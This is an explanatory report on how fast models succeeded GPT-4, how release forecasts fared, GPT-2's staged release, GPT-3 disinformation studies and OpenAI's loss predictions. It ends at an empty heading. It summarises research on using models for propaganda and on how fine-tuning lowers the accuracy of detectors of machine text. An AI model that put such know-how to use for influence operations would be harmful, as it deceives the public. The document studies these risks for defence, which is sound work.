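# How fast language models have succeeded GPT-4, how well the releases were forecast, and what the pace means for persuasive and deceptive uses

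## Model generations, capability measures and release dates

GPT-4 is a large language model, a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. The American company OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, described the launch as part of a heated and fast-moving competition. Many people expected a successor soon, and OpenAI encouraged them by writing in its launch post, *GPT-4*, that new versions would "now be coming out regularly".

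Two weeks later, Bourne (2023) reported two predictions in *OpenAI in hot seat over GPT-4 successor ambitions*. The first was that a model named GPT-4.5 would be released in September or October. The second came from Siqi Chen, chief executive of the startup Runway, who had heard that OpenAI would finish training GPT-5 in December and expected it to be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. OpenAI's leaders said they had not yet started training GPT-5.

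OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so if we go by names alone, the predictions were far too early. But OpenAI also released a revised GPT-4 in June 2023 (*Function calling and other API updates*, 2023), and its rival Anthropic released Claude 2 that July. How wrong the predictions were depends on what counts as a successor and which date counts as its arrival.

### How developers make a model

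In pre-training, the first of two training stages, the developer runs the program over an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it predicts each next word better. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Researchers watch it closely because prediction error falls in a regular way as compute grows. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the relation as roughly a power law, so developers get steady improvement by multiplying compute, while each further addition of a fixed amount reduces the error by less.

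After pre-training alone, a model only continues text, so it may respond to a question with almost anything. Further training, called post-training, shapes how it answers, and two models with identical pre-training can behave quite differently as a result. For GPT-4, OpenAI had people rank alternative answers, then rewarded the model for producing the kind they preferred. OpenAI found that this did not improve exam scores. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model resists popular falsehoods, GPT-4 was only slightly better than its predecessor GPT-3.5 before post-training and far better after it.

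Reasoning models take post-training further. The developer rewards the model for reaching correct answers after writing out long intermediate working, where it can try steps, check them and start again. Such a model uses more computation on each answer, and users can often choose how much. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early example. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, finds that capabilities began to grow faster in April 2024, roughly when these models appeared. The timing is only suggestive evidence of a link, but it is a reason not to treat pre-training compute as a stand-in for capability.

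### Four dates in a model's life

A model finishes training before its launch, usually out of public view. In early August 2022, about seven months before GPT-4 launched, OpenAI was already revising the model and planning its deployment.

A model's announcement date is the day its developer tells the public about it, and its limited release date is the day some outsiders get access. For GPT-4's text functions, both were 14 March 2023. Subscribers to the paid version of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, could use the model up to a cap, while software developers joined a waiting list for the API, the service through which other programs call the model. OpenAI also announced GPT-4's ability to interpret images that day but did not release it to the public, since it was still preparing the feature with a single partner.

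The GPT-4 API became generally available on 6 July 2023, judging by the date of SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches its GPT-4 API into general availability*. OpenAI at first opened the model only to developers who had already paid for API use, and promised access to new developers by the end of the month, according to its *GPT-4 API general availability*.

"Release" on its own means the first day people outside the developer can use a model, which was 14 March for GPT-4. Release cadence is the time between successive releases, by one developer or across the industry.

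Chen's rumour was about when GPT-5 would finish training, but within days journalists were reporting it as a release date. International Business Times ran the headline *GPT-5 Could Release By End Of The Year* above an article about the end of training, and MSPoweruser reported that GPT-5 would replace GPT-4 at the end of the year. If the rumour had been right and OpenAI had then spent as long preparing GPT-5 for release as it spent on GPT-4, the model would still have missed the reported date, reaching users in about July 2024.

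### Four meanings of "the next model"

| Meaning | A model that fits | Released | Time after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next name | GPT-4.5; GPT-5 for the next whole number | February 2025; August 2025 | 23 months; 29 months |
| The next large increase in training compute | Uncertain, because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's figure | – | – |
| The next clear gain in capability | o1 | December 2024 | 21 months |
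| Any newer release by anyone | Dolly 2.0, from the company Databricks | April 2023 | 4 weeks |

A generation is the step between two models that a developer gives successive whole numbers, such as GPT-4 and GPT-5. The developer chooses the number, which need not reflect the size of the improvement. GPT-4.5, for example, came out two months after o1 but scores clearly below it on Epoch AI's capability index.

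Training compute would be a firmer basis for comparing model generations if developers published it. OpenAI declined to disclose the figure for GPT-4, citing competition and safety, so outsiders have had to estimate it.

The date of the first clear gain over GPT-4 depends on how strictly "clear" is defined. Epoch AI publishes a margin of error with each model's score. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, from February 2024, is the first model in its table with a higher central estimate than GPT-4's, but the two margins overlap almost entirely. OpenAI's o1 is the first model whose whole margin lies above GPT-4's. That is a strict test, and a date between the two releases would also be reasonable.

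Dolly 2.0 was newer than GPT-4 but much weaker, so it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. It was an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it without the developer's oversight. A person planning to misuse a model may care more about that access than about how the model ranks in capability. For deceptive uses, the weakest sense of "next model", a model that is merely newer, can therefore still be relevant.

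### What the capability measures can compare

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a score. On MMLU, a well-known benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, OpenAI reported 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and 86.4% for GPT-4, so no later model could beat GPT-4 by more than 13.6 points. OpenAI's o3 had reached 93% by 2025, according to Epoch AI. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* reports that this tends to happen within one to three years, which is about the length of a model generation. Researchers would therefore have learned little about GPT-3 from a test hard enough for GPT-5, and most tests on which GPT-3 could score at all were saturated by the time GPT-5 arrived.

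Benchmarks have two more weaknesses for this purpose. Equal gains in score don't necessarily represent equal progress, since going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder than going from 50% to 55%. Test questions also leak into training data. OpenAI found parts of the BIG-bench benchmark in GPT-4's training data and dropped the result.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get round saturation by combining many benchmarks, 41 of them in the version that Epoch AI describes, into a single score per model. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind it, describes this as stitching: if some models took both an old test and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is, and that links models which never took the same test. The core of it is one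 equation:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise around the point where capability equals difficulty. The expected score at that point is 50%. In Epoch AI's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult, but as a model's ECI goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The method estimates all three quantities together from the scores alone, without release dates or compute, so it does not assume that newer or larger models are better.

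An ECI value is meaningful only in comparison with other values. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and other models' values can shift slightly when new results come in. Epoch AI intends a ten-point gain to mean the same anywhere on the scale, but whether it does is open to dispute. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in cleverness as the step from 85 to 100, because modelling assumptions set the intervals. The index also inherits the benchmarks' flaws, including developers' habit of tuning models to do well on them. It is imprecise for older models. The 90% margin around the first GPT-4 is 18 points wide, nearly the distance between the two anchors.

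METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures capability in a more natural unit, the time a skilled human needs to do a task. Its 50% time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), is the length of task that a model completes on half its attempts. METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks and records how long they take, then runs the model on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve of success against task length. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

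The hours in a time horizon describe the difficulty of a task, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish much faster than people do. A model with a two-hour horizon also does not have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

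Because time horizons are measured in units of time, they can show that a model handles tasks ten times as long as an earlier model could. Benchmark percentages and the ECI don't allow such ratios. The comparison holds only for the kinds of work tested, mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, and METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

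Time-horizon estimates are also imprecise. METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The suite has only about 230 tasks, and METR calls any estimate above 16 hours unreliable. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that other reasonable curves lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) moved only 14 of 33 models to a larger set of tasks and left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so comparing those three with the newest models mixes two versions of the test. These problems make the measure poor for ranking two models released a month apart, but they do little harm to a trend over several years. METR's researchers regard the slope of that trend as their main result, and it barely changes whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

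### Persuasion, deceptive use and influence operations

When METR described the limits of its task suite in January 2026, the suite contained no tasks involving extended exchange with a person. Persuasion involves a conversation or a message that someone reads, so researchers have to measure it on people. They usually report the persuasive effect, which is the difference in attitude, typically in percentage points, between people who saw a message or had a conversation and a control group who did not.

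A chatbot can persuade without deceit if it identifies itself as a chatbot and argues from true premises. Deceptive use means using a model to deceive people, for example by running a false persona or inventing evidence. The term does not cover a model's own tendency to mislead its users or developers. In its report on GPT-4, OpenAI also distinguished disinformation, which is intended to mislead, from misinformation, which is false but lacks that intent.

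*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines an influence operation as a covert or deceptive effort to influence the opinions of a target audience. The definition covers true messages as well as false ones, and any kind of actor, so a government that spreads accurate news through fake local accounts is running one. Some operations do not try to change minds. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, used false Facebook identities to bring protesters and counter-protesters to the same Islamic centre in Houston. Other operations try to crowd out an unwelcome story, and Goldstein and colleagues note that the quality of each message probably matters much less for those. A model that writes fluently at low cost may serve such an operation as well as a more persuasive model would.

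So the claim that a more capable model is also a more dangerous source of propaganda needs its own evidence. In 2023, OpenAI expected GPT-4 to be better than GPT-3 at producing misleading and persuasive text because of its performance at related language tasks. The inference was reasonable, but OpenAI was using tests of a model to predict effects on readers.

Lead time is the time from deciding to make a defence, study or rule until it works. Goldstein and colleagues held their expert workshop in October 2021 and published fifteen months later, in January 2023. They advised readers to plan for expected progress in models rather than for existing models.

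### How to read a forecast

Forecasters assign probabilities to many possible dates, but newspapers tend to print only one. In March 2023 Digital Trends reproduced a post saying that forecasters now expected AGI in October 2032, compared with 2057 a year earlier. A single date like this is often a median, meaning that the forecaster thinks the event is equally likely to happen before or after it. The date alone does not show how uncertain the forecaster is.

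Suppose a forecaster gives a model a 25% chance of being released before October, a 50% chance before the following March and a 75% chance before the December after that. The median is March, and the interquartile range runs from October to that December. The forecaster has put 25% on an earlier date and 25% on a later one or no release at all, so there is an even chance that the outcome will fall outside the range. One miss is therefore weak evidence against a forecaster. How far outside the range the outcome fell, and on which side, is more informative.

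A longer record allows a better test. If a well-calibrated forecaster makes 20 unrelated forecasts, about ten outcomes should fall inside the range, and the count will be between six and fourteen about 96% of the time. Eighteen inside would suggest that the ranges are too wide, and three would suggest overconfidence. However, forecasts about AI are rarely unrelated. Five forecasts that depend on the same delayed release will tend to miss together, so they provide little more evidence than one.

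The wording of a question can also determine whether a forecast proves correct. A question about when GPT-4 would become generally available would have closed sixteen weeks later than one about when outsiders could first use it, a gap easily large enough to put the outcome outside a narrow forecast range.

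## GPT-2 and GPT-3: a staged release and its successor

Four years before GPT-4, OpenAI delayed the release of a model for fear of deceptive uses. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version and withheld the training data and training code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, spam and phishing.

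Even the full model produced reasonable samples only about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI called its release decision an experiment and admitted that the decision might be wrong. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

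In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again within six months. In May it announced a "staged release" and began publishing larger versions of GPT-2 one at a time, studying the effects of each before releasing the next.

| Parameters | Released (2019) | Mean credibility, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | Not tested |
| 355 million | May | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August | 6.72 |
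| 1.5 billion | November | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from one of four outside groups that studied the larger versions before their release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises the contract that OpenAI drew up for such partners. Partners had to show OpenAI their manuscripts 30 days before submitting them and could not publish without its approval, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. Their evidence was therefore not fully independent of OpenAI, whose release decision it informed.

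### What OpenAI learned in nine months

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of the group Politiwatch tested how credible readers found GPT-2's news stories. In their first study, they had the model continue a New York Times article and picked the most readable three or four of every 20 attempts. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66% of the time. The two larger versions scored about 75%, statistically similar to the original Times article.

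But people had picked out the best stories, so the study measured a person and a model working together. In a second study, Kreps and McCain used a program to remove advertisements and other clutter, and nobody selected the stories. They recruited 200 people per model, each of whom read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Each step up in size roughly doubled the number of parameters, but the first step raised the combined score by 0.65 points and the second by only 0.19, an increase that could have been chance. OpenAI said this small increase made it more inclined to release the largest version.

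The result is limited because the models wrote every story from the first sentence of a single article, about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and Kreps and McCain gave no score for a genuine article on the same scale. In their comments, many readers explained away errors because the story seemed plausible, and although some suspected "fake news", none suggested that the author was not human. This helps explain the small gap between models, since larger versions improved most in accuracy, which mattered less to readers than believability.

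Software was better than people at detecting GPT-2's text, but not accurate enough to moderate a website. OpenAI's first detector was a simple program that classified text by the words and word pairs it contained. It correctly classified 88% of samples when the text came from the smallest model and 74% when it came from the largest, where guessing would give 50%. A stronger detector, built on the language model RoBERTa, reached about 95% on the largest.

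To see why 95% accuracy is too low, suppose a website checks a million posts, 10,000 of them written by a model, and its detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It catches 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 written by people, so about 84% of its flags are wrong. With 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag only 990. OpenAI estimated in August that a working system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

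Users can also make a model's text harder to detect by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a small, specialised set of texts. After OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of a simple detector built for the original model fell to 76%. A detector trained on a small model's text also did worse on a larger model's text, although training on the larger model's text worked well for both. A detector built for one model may therefore be less accurate on its successor.

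Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's terrorism centre fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and it produced propaganda that broadly kept to each ideology. GROVER, an existing detector, missed most of it but almost never mislabelled human writing as machine-generated. The researchers therefore argued that even a few flags on one network of accounts would be reasonable grounds for suspicion.

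OpenAI also watched forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical understanding, and no sign that anyone was writing the code to do it. Solaiman and colleagues attribute this talk, which had declined by mid-May, to press coverage of the original announcement. If they are right, OpenAI's own warning about misuse led some people to discuss it. The monitoring could not rule out misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals, who don't plan in public. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

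### Who copied GPT-2, and when

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, replicated GPT-2 and wrote in June 2019 that he intended to publish his version, but he changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a similar model in August, partly to show that it could be done. By then OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a model of the same kind with 8.3 billion parameters.

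OpenAI withheld the full model for nearly nine months, but anyone determined to use something similar had to wait only about six, until August. OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version that same month, and readers found its stories almost as credible as the full model's.

OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, the same day The Next Web published *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). Other developers had released larger models since August, but OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

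### GPT-3 and the news-article experiment

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, in May 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2. It could also pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, the text that a user gives it, whereas earlier models often needed fine-tuning. This lowered the skill needed for both good and bad uses.

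Brown and colleagues tested whether people could tell GPT-3's news articles from human ones. They gave models of eight sizes 25 headlines and subtitles from the website newser.com and had them write articles of about 200 words. Each model first saw three earlier news articles as examples. A program chose the outputs, so nobody could pick the best. For each model, around 80 people in the United States read a mixture of human and machine articles and rated each on a five-point scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine". The accuracy figures leave out "I don't know" answers, and guessing would give 50%.

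| Model's parameters | Readers' accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million, deliberately bad | 86% | 83–90% |
| 125 million | 76% | 72–80% |
| 350 million | 61% | 58–65% |
| 760 million | 68% | 64–72% |
| 1.3 billion | 62% | 59–65% |
| 2.7 billion | 62% | 58–65% |
| 6.7 billion | 60% | 56–63% |
| 13 billion | 55% | 52–58% |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 52% | 49–54% |

The test included the deliberately bad model to check that participants were paying attention. Accuracy fell as models grew, though not at every step. GPT-2 was not in the test, but the 1.3-billion-parameter model was close to it in size. Readers beat guessing by 12 percentage points on that model and by only 2 on GPT-3. Longer articles did not help them, as accuracy on GPT-3 was again 52% in a second test with articles of about 500 words.

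Instructions and examples seem to help people only a little in telling machine text from human text. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of the research, cites a study in which people who received both still reached only about 55% accuracy. The test was also close to its limit in 2020, since accuracy cannot fall much below 50% unless readers start to find machine text more human than human text. It therefore could not have shown whether GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at passing for a person.

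A disinformation campaign also needs more than text that passes for human writing. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 still repeated and contradicted itself, and noted that if a social media bot writes nonsense 1% of the time, a person has to check everything it writes. They reported no successful misuse by the low- and mid-skilled groups they had watched since GPT-2. Professional threat analysts had seen no change in the operations of better-resourced groups either. The analysts thought language models might not yet be worth a serious investment, because nobody had shown convincingly that they were better than existing ways of producing text, and because the models' output was hard to control.

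### CSET's disinformation tests

A year later, in May 2021, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tested GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns and described the tasks in *Truth, Lies and Automation*.

GPT-3 was best at writing many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial, which it did with little human help. It also did well at expanding a headline into a story with a chosen slant, and fine-tuning made the results consistent. Andrew Lohn, one of the researchers, told Breaking Defense (2021) that a small dataset and half an hour of training had been enough to make the model write like the New York Times.

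The other results are harder to judge. GPT-3 rewrote news articles from a new point of view reasonably well, but the study was small. It easily imitated the style of the QAnon conspiracy theory, but the researchers could not tell how potential followers would respond. With human guidance, it produced within minutes messages that targeted particular racial or religious groups and used stereotypes and racist language.

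CSET reports a change in readers' opinions only for the sixth task, persuasion. After people saw five short messages about sanctions on China, written by GPT-3 and selected by humans, the share who opposed sanctions doubled. A doubling can be a small change in percentage points if few people held the view to begin with, and the human selection makes it hard to say how much of the effect was due to the model. A later experiment, described in a policy brief by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024), found GPT-3's articles nearly as persuasive as real covert propaganda.

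GPT-3 did not fail any of the six tasks outright. It tended to wander off the subject and take extreme positions, but CSET's researchers thought these faults mattered less in disinformation than in other writing. They expected GPT-3 to help the people who run disinformation campaigns write far more messages of moderate to high quality, but not to replace those people. As Axios (2021) reported, they judged that no existing autonomous system could do all the work of Russia's Internet Research Agency. They considered their results a low estimate, since a government could put more money and skill into the work.

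### What the staged release gained

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper about 15 months after announcing GPT-2 and about six months after releasing the full GPT-2 model. Outsiders could not use GPT-3 until somewhat later. Anyone could download GPT-2, but a year after the GPT-3 paper, CSET's researchers still needed OpenAI to grant them access to GPT-3.

The staged release did not keep the technology from capable people, as Gokaslan and Cohen had shown and OpenAI had conceded from the start. By November, Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy was no longer workable, because motivated people could replicate the model from what OpenAI had already published. They argued that the delay mainly affected people with low or moderate skills and had given researchers time to study the risks.

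Rowan Zellers and colleagues found that the largest version of their model, GROVER, detected text from its own family with 92% accuracy. They concluded that developers should release strong generators so that defenders can build detectors. OpenAI replied that a release also helps attackers and that detectors can fail. Its tests also weakened their argument, because RoBERTa, which is not designed to generate text, made a better detector than a GPT-2 of similar size. Good detectors did need samples of the large model's output, but OpenAI had published those in May, six months before the model itself. Even so, OpenAI cited better detection as one reason for releasing the full model.

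Another criticism of staged release is that the developer chooses who gets early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) supports outside audits during a staged release but proposes that a neutral board make that choice, since auditors who depend on the developer may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. The concern applies to OpenAI, whose contract with its partners gave it a say over publication.

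Nobody knows whether the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse before the full release, and Brown and colleagues reported no successful misuse in the months after it. These findings are equally consistent with a successful precaution and with a model too unreliable to be worth misusing. The clearer benefits were knowledge and a release method that others could copy. GROVER's developers also released their model gradually. But staged release works only while the developer keeps control of the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose parameters leaked 12 days after its developer first offered it as an online service.

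Some of what OpenAI learned was still useful for GPT-3. Solaiman and colleagues had advised websites to look at signals such as how fast an account writes and how many accounts share an internet address, as well as the text. In 2021 CSET's researchers recommended targeting the fake accounts that spread a campaign's messages, because GPT-3's writing was too hard to tell from a person's. Account signals do not depend on how well a model writes, so defences built on them do not have to be rebuilt for each new model.

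## GPT-4: what its developer predicted and what it did not

Nearly three years passed between the GPT-3 paper and the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI published the *GPT-4 Technical Report* alongside the model and attached a system card, which describes the risks it had found and the safeguards it had added. OpenAI withheld most technical details but did describe an unusual attempt to predict GPT-4's performance before training finished.

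### The gain over GPT-3.5

OpenAI tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a set of benchmarks and many exams written for people.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated bar exam (out of 400) | 213 | 298 |
| MMLU, questions in 57 subjects | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| HumanEval, short programming tasks | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| GRE Quantitative (130 to 170) | 147 | 163 |
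| GRE Writing (out of 6) | 4 | 4 |
| AP English Literature (1 to 5) | 2 | 2 |
| AMC 10, a school mathematics contest (out of 150) | 36 | 30 |

A quarter of the HumanEval problems had leaked into GPT-4's training data, but this made little difference, since the model still scored 65.6% on the rest. OpenAI also reported a rise from 57.1% to 92.0% on GSM-8K, a test of school mathematics, but that comparison is less fair because OpenAI had deliberately trained GPT-4 on some of the test's practice problems.

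GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on the essays in the GRE, an American exam for applicants to graduate school. Candidates have to argue a position, which makes the essays the closest thing in the table to a test of persuasive writing. The evidence is weak, because each model wrote each essay once, one or two people graded it, and OpenAI found both essay questions in GPT-4's training data.

OpenAI also asked people to compare the two models' answers to 5,214 real user prompts without telling them which model wrote each answer. They preferred GPT-4's answer 70.2% of the time, and 61.1% of the time when it was compared with GPT-3.5 Turbo, another version of the older model. The size of the improvement therefore depended partly on which predecessor OpenAI chose.

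### The dispute over the bar exam

The most widely repeated claim about GPT-4 was that it scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, which American law graduates must pass to practise. GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%. Researchers at the legal technology company Casetext and at Stanford ran the test for OpenAI.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, objected to the comparison group behind the 90th-percentile figure, which was people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Many of them were retaking it after failing in July. Martínez put GPT-4 at about the 68th percentile of July candidates. The Tech Tribune reports that he put it at the 62nd percentile of first-time takers overall and the 42nd on the essays. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who ran the original test reject his conclusion.

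Martínez told a legal education course that the fairest comparison was probably with first-time candidates, or with people who had passed if the aim was to compare GPT-4 with a working lawyer (Live Science, *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*). His objection does not affect the score itself. A separate paper put GPT-4's score at 297, which Tech Brew (2024) notes is enough to pass everywhere that uses the exam. The rise from 213 to 298 is the safer figure for comparing two models because it does not depend on who else took the exam that month.

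### How OpenAI predicted the loss

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Its loss measures prediction error, and is high when the model gave little probability to the word that came next. OpenAI wanted to know GPT-4's loss in advance because a training run of that size is too expensive to repeat with different settings. If engineers can predict the loss from cheaper runs, they can tune the settings on those runs and notice if the expensive one goes wrong.

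OpenAI first developed training methods that behaved consistently across many sizes of model. It then used them to train a series of small models, none with more than 1/10,000 of GPT-4's training compute, and measured each one's loss on a collection of OpenAI's own program code that it had kept out of the training data. Through those results it fitted a curve:

L(C) = aC^b + c

L(C) is the final loss of a model trained with compute C. The last term, c, is the minimum loss, which more compute cannot lower because even a perfect model cannot always predict the next word. The other term, aC^b, is the part that compute can reduce. The constant a sets its size, and b, which is negative, sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows.

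Some invented numbers show how the extrapolation works. Suppose four small models, trained with a ten-millionth, a millionth, a hundred-thousandth and a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, have losses of 2.50, 2.19, 1.95 and 1.75. These losses fit a curve with a floor of 1.00, on which each tenfold increase in compute removes about a fifth of the loss above the floor. Four more tenfold increases reach GPT-4's compute, where the predicted loss is 1.30. Repeating the last drop of 0.20 four times would give 0.95, which is impossible because it is below the floor. The forecast therefore depends on the right shape of curve as well as good measurements.

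OpenAI made its prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began and used no partial results from the run. It reports that the curve predicted the final loss "with high accuracy", and its graph shows GPT-4 on the fitted line. This is impressive for an extrapolation over a factor of 10,000. But outsiders can't check it closely, because OpenAI did not publish a, b, c or the size of the error, and its graph gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. OpenAI also announced the forecast together with the outcome, so readers have to trust its account of when it made the forecast.

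### How OpenAI predicted part of the coding score

Few people care about loss for its own sake, so OpenAI also tried to forecast something closer to a useful skill. HumanEval asks a model to write short functions in the programming language Python and runs each one to see if it works. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that succeed. OpenAI found that pass rates roughly followed another power law:

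−average of log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

The average is over a set of problems. The positive constants α and k were fitted to smaller models, this time ones trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. The logarithm turns the pass rate, which cannot go above 100%, into a quantity that can keep shrinking towards zero as models improve. For example, if α were 0.2 and k were 0.25, a typical pass rate would rise from 32% at a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to 82% at its full compute.

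The method has trouble with hard problems. A small model that solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts will probably fail all of the first thousand, which gives a measured success rate of zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its predictions before training ended. They were very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one it graphed, and almost as accurate for the others. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

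The 15 excluded problems, although few, matter because people worried about a new model mostly want to know what it will be able to do that earlier models could not do at all. Small models score zero on such tasks, so there is no trend from which to predict a larger model's score.

### A trend that reversed

OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. It gave an example from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. One winning task, Hindsight Neglect, tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. If someone wins a bet that had terrible odds, the right answer is still that they should not have taken it.

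Accuracy on this task had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend and did well. Extrapolating from small models would have wrongly predicted a further decline, even with more data from them. One possible explanation is that middling models have learned to pay attention to the outcome of the bet, but only better models have learned that it is irrelevant.

The loss curve also could not have predicted how post-training would affect GPT-4's truthfulness, because the curve describes only pre-training. Burtell and Woodside note in *Artificial Influence* (2023) that language models had historically become more likely to repeat common misconceptions as they became more capable. Post-training may have reversed this trend, since it raised GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA from about 29% to 59%.

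### Why a predictable loss does not give predictable abilities

The loss is an average over an enormous number of words, most of which have nothing to do with any particular skill, so it can fall smoothly while a skill appears suddenly. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish about 1% of its attempts. At 90% per step it finishes 12%, at 95% it finishes 36%, and at 99% it finishes 82%. Someone watching only the finished tasks would see almost nothing and then a leap, although the model's accuracy on each step had been improving steadily.

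Scores on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU are hard to predict for a different reason. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty to the probability a model gives to the wrong options. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 30% and the most tempting wrong one 25% answers correctly. A larger model might give the right answer 40%, which means a lower loss, but give the wrong one 45% and so answer incorrectly. To predict the score, a forecaster would have to predict how the probability of each wrong answer changes with scale, as well as that of the right answer.

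Models can also gain new abilities after pre-training. In the system card, OpenAI warned other developers that further training, or just prompting a model to reason step by step, could cause a jump in the same model's abilities. A forecast based on compute alone would miss such a jump.

OpenAI said it would keep registering predictions before large training runs and hoped this would become common practice. Researchers were still looking for better prediction methods in 2025, in papers such as *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) and *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025).

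### The gap between training and release

OpenAI's two equations estimate how good a model trained with a given amount of compute will be. Neither contains a term for time, and they don't predict when a developer will have that compute, how long the training will take or what the developer will do with the finished model.

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, about seven months before its release. OpenAI says it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before the launch, and that some of the safety work began earlier, on unfinished versions of the model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said the company waited six months before the release when asked about an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023).

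OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August to look for dangerous behaviour. More than 50 eventually took part, with expertise ranging from disinformation to chemistry. OpenAI used their findings to train the model to refuse harmful requests, and reports that GPT-4 complied with such requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5. It ran its multiple-choice exams on a version of the model dated 1 March, and carried out its own adversarial tests of the launch version on 10 March, four days before the release.

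OpenAI's work in these months changed GPT-4's behaviour, but post-training barely affected its exam scores. Most of the ability that surprised people in March 2023 therefore already existed the previous August, when only OpenAI and the people it chose could see it. Outsiders had much less warning than they had with GPT-2, whose staged release showed them roughly what was coming.

### What the forecasters advised

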